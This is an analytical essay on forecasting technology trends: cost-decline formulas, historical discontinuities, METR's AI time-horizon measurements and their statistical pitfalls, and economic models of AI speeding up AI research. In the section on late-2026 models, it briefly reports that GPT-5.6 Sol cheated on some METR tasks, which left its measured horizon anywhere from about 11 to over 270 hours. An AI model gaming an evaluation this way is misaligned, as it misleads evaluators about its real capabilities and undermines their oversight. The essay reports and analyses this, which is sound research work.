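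Fast progress does not make the halving time easier to estimate in relative terms. Across Farmer and Lafond's technologies, volatility rises by about 0.76 for each unit increase in the rate of improvement. The log cost of milk falls by 0.02 a year with a volatility of 0.02, and that of DNA sequencing falls by 0.84 a year with a volatility of 0.83. For a fast-improving technology that follows this relationship, the trend's halving time is between about 0.65 and 2.2 times its estimate with 10 past changes in log cost, and between about 0.8 and 1.3 times with 40. These ranges do not allow for serial correlation.

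### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The squared errors grew with the horizon τ roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent.

Setting θ to 0.63 removed the discrepancy, but they chose that value to match those errors, so the fit isn't quite independent confirmation. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the weighted average was only 0.25, a value their tests rejected. The higher figure may therefore be compensating for something else, such as trends that slowly change. Still, a single constant matched the errors at nearly all 20 horizons, which wasn't guaranteed.

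Forecast errors kept shrinking as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, about as much as expected if the drift stays constant. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from the middle of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. Nearly three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the oil shock of 1973.

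For solar panels, they used all 33 available yearly changes and forecast that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Forecasts for energy technologies have more often been too pessimistic about costs. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test in which Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws with what happened to six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) also observes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions, and finds biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves. These methods also have the problem that the ceiling is unseen.

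The formula assumes constant drift and volatility. Farmer and Lafond's series contain some breaks in trend, and the observed errors include the effects of these breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion is reasonable for the price of polystyrene over 20 years, but a new growth mode is by definition a change in the drift, and a larger one than any in these series. The formula can therefore bound the doubling time of the present mode, but not the doubling time of the next mode or the probability that one arrives.

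### Counting jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, went looking for breaks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came:

size of jump = (new level − last level) / past yearly progress − years since the last level

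AI Impacts measures a jump as the years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that passed. In its example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure.

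| Size of jump | All jumps | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88, in 20 trends | 20, in 16 trends |
| At least 100 years | 39, in 15 trends | 14, in 12 trends |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events affected more than one trend. The development of nuclear weapons was among the most dramatic. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

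Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list never jumped 10 or more years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Grace found the trend so smooth that a 2008 rating only four years ahead of it stands out.

Grace suggests several possible reasons for the nuclear jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Also, by the time physicists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. By contrast, people had been improving chess programs for decades, which left fewer easy gains to find all at once.

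### How the metric and the sample affect the count

The nuclear jump depends on measuring explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though its cost data are weak. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

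Jumps were generally most common in measures that people cared about only indirectly. AI Impacts' 16 "product features", such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a follow-up to the investigation, notes that building height hardly tracked the underlying technology, because builders could often have gone higher but had no reason to. A jump in building height may therefore reflect only someone's desire for a taller building, not an advance in technology.

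A jump can also come from two smooth trends that cross. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one could, it was already about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Grace thinks people watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. AI might cause such a jump in an economic measure if it improved steadily but became useful for some job only once it could do all of it.

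The curve one extrapolates matters as much as the metric. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts gives it a jump of around 400 years, assuming linear or exponential growth. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, with a blow-up date in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. (Ships did not become infinitely large in the 1860s, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one.)

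Measuring jumps in years also makes them much easier to find in slow trends. The brightness of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year before 1943, so a lamp 5% brighter than expected would have been ten years early. In a trend that doubles every year, a result must be a thousand times above the trend to be ten years early. We would therefore find few jumps in fast-moving measures of AI this way, even if progress there were quite uneven. Dividing each deviation from the trend by the expected forecast error, as Farmer and Lafond do, would allow a fairer comparison.

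The way the trends were selected inflates the count of jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty, and deliberately chose technologies and metrics that looked discontinuous. The share of trends with a large, robust jump, 32%, is therefore at best a rough upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, such jumps occurred only about once in a thousand years per trend and accounted for only about 14% of all progress.

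Grace reports, as a quick observation, that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. This may be the most useful finding for forecasting growth modes, because a jump may be a sign that faster progress will follow. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts puts the rate after the jump at 5.7 degrees a year. However, the same few data points define both the jump and the new rate, so jumps and rate changes would sometimes coincide even if they were unrelated.

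### Progress in bursts

Two papers from 2026 use far more data than AI Impacts had and study progress that is uneven on a smaller scale. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and took the highest level to date as the frontier. They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next.

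In the 29 capabilities studied most closely, 49 of 63 runs of advances (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average. The method produces part of this pattern. A frontier defined as the highest value so far cannot fall, so one year with unusually good products looks like a leap followed by stagnation, even if the technology is improving steadily. And a period chosen because it starts with a large gain will tend to have smaller gains afterwards.

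Their forecasting test is more informative. For 204 capabilities, they tried to predict the next advance from four facts about the frontier's own history. They then added twenty measures of the surrounding market, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products. Farmer and Lafond had expected additional data on production, research and patents to improve forecasts. Here, the market measures made forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Advances that the larger model rated 30% to 40% likely happened only 10% of the time. As with Nagy and colleagues' combined law, the added variables mostly gave the model more ways to fit noise.

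Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts to solve about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. In every field, records (attempts that beat all earlier ones) came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. They explain this with a model in which people sometimes try a completely new approach and otherwise improve one part of the best existing solution at a time. In the model, successes cluster because each one opens up another part to work on.

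This clustering makes the near future easier to predict and the distant future harder. If records were independent, the variance in their number could not exceed the average, so with an average of 100 records the standard deviation would be at most 10. Yin and Wang found that the variance grows roughly with the square of the average, which keeps the standard deviation at a roughly constant fraction of the average. Some tasks therefore end up far ahead of similar ones, and early luck accounts for much of the gap.

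Farmer and Lafond's variance also contains a squared term, but it comes from not knowing the drift and shrinks as the data series gets longer. The spread that Yin and Wang found would remain even if one knew the average path of similar tasks exactly. Yin and Wang counted records per attempt and did not measure the size of each improvement or the time it took. Their result is therefore a reason to expect wider errors in forecasts of a single frontier, such as the best score on one benchmark, but it does not bound a doubling time. Over horizons of up to 20 years, Farmer and Lafond found no sign that forecast errors for technology prices grow faster than their formula predicts.

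## The length of tasks AI can do

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast because progress comes in bursts, and most AI benchmarks also lack a natural unit. If a model's score on a test rises from 60% to 70%, we can't tell from the scores whether that step is larger or smaller than the one from 70% to 80%. METR's time horizon instead measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, in human working time. METR's published doubling times for this measure range from about seven months down to about three, mostly because the fits cover different years.

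### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI model then tries each task about six times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

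probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, but it describes success against task length and implies no ceiling on progress. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve gives a success rate of 93% on ten-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. The last figure is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

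A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

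The last step is to fit a straight line, as in the first section, using only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. In March 2025 METR did this with 170 tasks and models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was just under an hour. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

### Seven months, four months or three

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks. Its last two columns use the newer figures, and the final one starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and counts a month as 167 working hours.

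| Start of the fit | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Growth per year | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Changing the tasks cuts it by about a fifth, because it lowers estimates at the start of the trend and raises them at the end. The estimated task lengths for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the old and new sets measure slightly different things.

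The 2019 row matches so well partly because the two fits share much of their data. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models and none from before 2023, so the newer fit uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Most other estimates of the doubling time in recent years fall between three and a half and five months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* summarises the success curves in other ways and gets 111 to 130 days. *WeirdML time horizons* gets about five months from a separate benchmark, though language models guessed how long its tasks would take humans.

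Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating the time tasks take humans to their difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

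This could produce a false acceleration, since a model would cross the easy stretch quickly, but the horizon grew faster after that stretch than within it. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, near the bottom of the stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, past the top. The horizon doubled every 174 days between those two models, then every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The easy stretch therefore probably makes the acceleration look smaller than it is.

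### Opus 4.5's level and the slope of the trend

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of three and a half doublings. One of the project's main researchers, writing for METR, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

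The same researcher stood by the long-run slope, and a two-point calculation shows why. On a logarithmic axis, one straight line runs to Opus 4.5 from GPT-2, assuming GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019. A second runs to Opus 4.5 from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in May 2024.

| Opus 4.5's horizon | Doubling time since GPT-2 | Doubling time since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
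| 1 hour 49 minutes | 7.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 6.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 20 hours 25 minutes | 5.4 months | 2.6 months |

An elevenfold uncertainty in the level changes the doubling time by less than a third over almost seven years, but by a factor of two over 18 months. METR's actual fits use more than two models, which makes them more stable, but the long-run slope is still well known and the recent slope, which matters more for a forecast, is not. An error in the slope causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast goes, as it does for technology prices.

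Errors in the human times also mostly affect the level. If every task actually took people half as long, every horizon would halve and the line would move down without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

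An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and neither this test nor METR's data can exclude one. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are twice as long as the true times, the newest models' horizons are one doubling too high, while the older models' horizons are unaffected. A period since 2024 that appeared to contain seven doublings of 89 days would then contain six of 104 days. ErnestScribbler also worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

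### What the success curve does to a horizon

Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every success curve flatter than the results warranted. For a strong model, nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, where a flatter curve implies more failures than the model had. The fit compensated by shifting the whole curve toward longer tasks, which raised the horizon. For weak models, the penalty lowered the horizon, so it steepened the trend at both ends.

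Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the correction hardly changes the trend.

METR then tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to them because it was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The table converts each change into months of progress, again at 131 days per doubling.

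| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Equivalent progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 12 hours | |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | 1.8 months |
| The same β for all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2.2 months |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.8 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3.2 months |
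| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.0 months |

The second row is odd because improving a model's record lowers its score. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been trivial. The standard curve gives such failures almost no probability unless it is shallow, so a few of them flatten it and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Using one slope for all models avoids much of this, and it also predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than any other curve METR tried. That makes 8 hours 20 minutes more believable than 12 hours.

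The time a person takes on a task is a rough measure of its length. About 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of METR's estimate of the true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a successful attempt are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks on the list are therefore likely to be overestimated. To correct for this noise, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

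The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects, and I agree, that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

All these analyses lower the horizon, the strictest by more than half. But even that reduction equals only five months of progress, which is small compared with the effect of choosing 2019 or 2024 as the start date.

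METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Over the long run, it has risen at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, but the two diverged in late 2025. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to about 27. However, both horizons come from the same formula with only two constants, so they aren't separate measurements, and failures on very short tasks lower the 80% horizon while raising the 50% horizon. A 99% horizon would be more relevant to work where mistakes have serious consequences, but METR says measuring it would require around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

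### A horizon relative to people

People also fail long tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the fixed-success-rate horizon over the same period.

To calculate it, one fits the same kind of success curve to people and finds where the two curves cross. On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, both are straight lines:

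log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

with t in minutes. METR's human testers succeeded half the time at 98 minutes, with b at 0.38, which makes a 2.51. For Opus 4.5, b was 0.40 and a was 3.27. The lines cross where

log₂(t) = (3.27 − 2.51) / (0.40 − 0.38) = 38

which is 2^38 minutes. With unrounded constants the answer is 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. GPT-5's lines had crossed at four and a half hours.

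The denominator is a small difference between two uncertain slopes, and the horizon becomes infinite when that difference reaches zero. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a b of 0.41, the lines would cross at about 500 years. The result depends just as much on the human figures. METR has always downplayed these because it gave the testers poor incentives to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve puts the testers' success rate on 16-hour tasks at only 22%. If well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of those tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would drop from 845,000 years to 36 minutes.

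So the 1.9 months mainly measures how quickly two slopes approached each other. It does not forecast how soon AI will do month-long projects, and a quantity that goes to infinity has no lasting doubling time. The post is right, though, that a model can succeed less than 50% of the time on long tasks and still do better than the people METR tested.

### Four curves through the same results

A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two steps with a single fit. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability score, with the ability scores following a curve over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Three other curve shapes fitted the results about equally well.

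| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law (sub- or superexponential) | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

One well-known forecast uses a task length of 125 years as the point at which AI could take over coding. The straight line and the quadratic give mean dates for reaching that length that are two and a half years apart. A reader who believes in the fourth curve would not expect AI to reach a task length of even one month.

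The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbolas for population and output. The results contained so little information about that date that the estimate stayed close to the initial assumption. The interval around the 4.3-month estimate is too narrow because the method treats the human times as exact.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that models going back to 2019 would fit some of these curves badly. When the author added them, the four scores stayed close, but the longer series has a visible kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well. METR had found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* repeated that comparison with newer models and without GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the exponential's advantage nearly disappeared, with a weight of 0.55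 against 0.45 for the hyperbola. Much of the case for a plain exponential therefore depends on two early models, one of which METR could test only through a substitute.

The reanalysis also argued that METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects most of that variation, and the author withdrew part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons twice as long as METR's, partly because the model treated tasks with measured times separately from tasks with estimated times.

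### How the curves have done since

The logistic curve has done worst so far. In the first section, the one Ge and colleagues fitted to the horizons had an inflection point in June 2025. After that, the horizons should have grown by fewer minutes each month, but they grew by more.

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | Increase per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | |
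| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 minutes | about 160 minutes |

The longest horizon in June 2025 was about two hours, and the fitted curve missed the data by only about five minutes on average. The curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so the ceiling must have been near four hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which rules out that ceiling but not a higher one. METR declines to fit logistic curves because early data cannot locate the ceiling.

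One prominent superexponential forecast also failed, but by overestimating growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, extended the 80% horizon along a curve that reached four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve and did not expect a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon by December. The longest horizon at the end of the year was about half an hour, and even Opus 4.6 later reached only about 70 minutes. This counts against an early and steep superexponential curve, but a gentler one, such as the quadratic in the reanalysis, fits the same models well.

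The constant seven-month doubling has fared badly too. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, it gives 3.4 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly a careful forecast looked too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about half of the predicted 24 hours. However, the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, the three doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* give 7, 8 and 9.6 hours for Opus 4.6's release. All three values lie inside the interval, so this one imprecise measurement is not enough to tell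 which doubling time is right.

The remaining possibilities are a break in an otherwise exponential trend and growth that keeps speeding up. Progress on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks also became about twice as fast in early 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the break. Around then, AI companies were also starting to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. If that caused the break, growth might return to its old rate once such training takes up a large share of the companies' computing power and can no longer grow faster than the total.

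A fair test for a break has to penalise both the extra slope and the freedom to choose the date of the break. Equal numbers of points on the index also represent equal amounts of progress only because the scale defines them that way. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration.

There may have been a second break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is now speeding up AI research. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Two such changes in two years would look more like superexponential growth than a single break. But this estimate covers one company over one year,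 and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The task set in late 2026

Results from the models released since then could have settled some of this, but the tests have become too easy for those models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated, a month after its release.

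In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on what the model could do. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, but also with much faster progress, because the tasks were too easy.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, caused a different problem by cheating on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not endorse any of these figures. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

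By November, METR was describing new models mostly in words. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, which add tasks estimated to take humans much longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks let the test set distinguish between strong models again, at least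 on work that can be checked, but their lengths are estimates, which were already the weakest part of the older set.

Differences between kinds of work also limit what a single curve can predict. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A forecast of economic growth depends on the fields where AI lags as well as those where it leads.

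### Longer tasks, more timings and older models

In the reanalysis, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon (167 hours) in November 2027. The exponential curve reaches it ten months later, so at 4.3 months per doubling, it gives a horizon of about 33 hours in November 2027. Telling the two curves apart at that date requires many tasks between 33 and 167 hours long, and intervals that extend no more than about a factor of two on either side of the estimate. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended more than a factor of five above its estimate.

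Timing more human attempts at each task would make the task lengths more precise. Based on METR's figures for noise, four successful attempts would give a task's length to within a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 in 80% of cases, compared with a factor of almost 4 when the length is estimated instead of timed. But timing four attempts at each of thirty 160-hour tasks would take 19,200 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. The people timed on tasks of different lengths would also need to be equally skilled, because more attempts would not remove bias caused by differences in skill.

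Longer tasks are also harder to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while projects that take people months usually involve collaboration and feedback along the way. METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over many exchanges, so a three-year horizon has no agreed meaning. Two reasonable ways of extending the task set could give different trends.

Researchers therefore need to test many old models on each new set of tasks, because otherwise a change of tasks looks like a change in growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, largely because the tasks changed. Remeasuring the models from 2023 and 2024 would show most directly whether the trend really changed then, but companies have already withdrawn some of them. Models with downloadable weights can still be tested on any new tasks, so fitting a separate trend to them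 would be a useful check, even though they are usually some months behind the best models.

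## AI that speeds up AI research

People did most of the research behind the trends in the previous section. As AI systems take over more of it, each advance in AI helps to produce the next, and progress may depart from a curve fitted to the years of human research. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that such feedback would either fizzle or explode, but declined to quantify it. Economists have since reduced the question to a single exponent, which they can try to estimate.

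### The exponent for self-improving research

The standard model concerns the efficiency of AI software, A. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the training time needed to match GPT-2 as one measure of A. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months.

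The economist Charles Jones published the underlying equation in 1995, as a model of technology in general:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is research labour and δ scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve.

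Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is the computing power C times A. Replacing L with C × A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation from the first section with scale exponent B = λ − β. Progress slows if β is larger than λ, stays exponential if the two are equal, and becomes hyperbolic if λ is larger.

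*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses r for 1 + B because it writes the equation for the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate. Other authors use r for the ratio λ/β. The two definitions are easy to confuse because progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either, but the ratio does not determine B. For example, λ = 0.6 with β = 0.3 and λ = 0.2 with β = 0.1 both give a ratio of 2, but B is 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 5 years in the first case and 15 in the second.

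Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in how intelligent each AI researcher is. The equation also starts from the day AI can do everything a human researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that day. In its model, better technology separately increases the research that AI does per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of AI labour on some of them cannot make up for a shortage of people on the rest.

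### Estimating the returns to research

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. If A grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. λ/β then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both. Each year, staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three and the supply of AI chips by a factor of 3.3. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Weighting the two growth rates by spending, with 2.5 for staff, gives threefold annual growth in research effort. The estimates for A vary much more. The table below, which is an illustration and not a published result, combines them with the threefold growth in effort. Its last column assumes that λ is 1 and that AI labour can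 replace every other input to research.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth in A per year | λ/β | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, at the scale of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| Pretraining only, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0 |
| All of model development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| All of model development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.52 |

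Progress slows in the first row and becomes hyperbolic in the last two. These outcomes differ only because researchers disagree about how fast software has improved. Growth in effort is also uncertain because nobody has published how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

Earlier work was no more conclusive. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied the returns to software research in 2024 and found that they might be high enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) call the evidence for this imperfect and mixed in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson re-examined the historical record in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, so any acceleration would have to come from AI labour or some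 other feedback.

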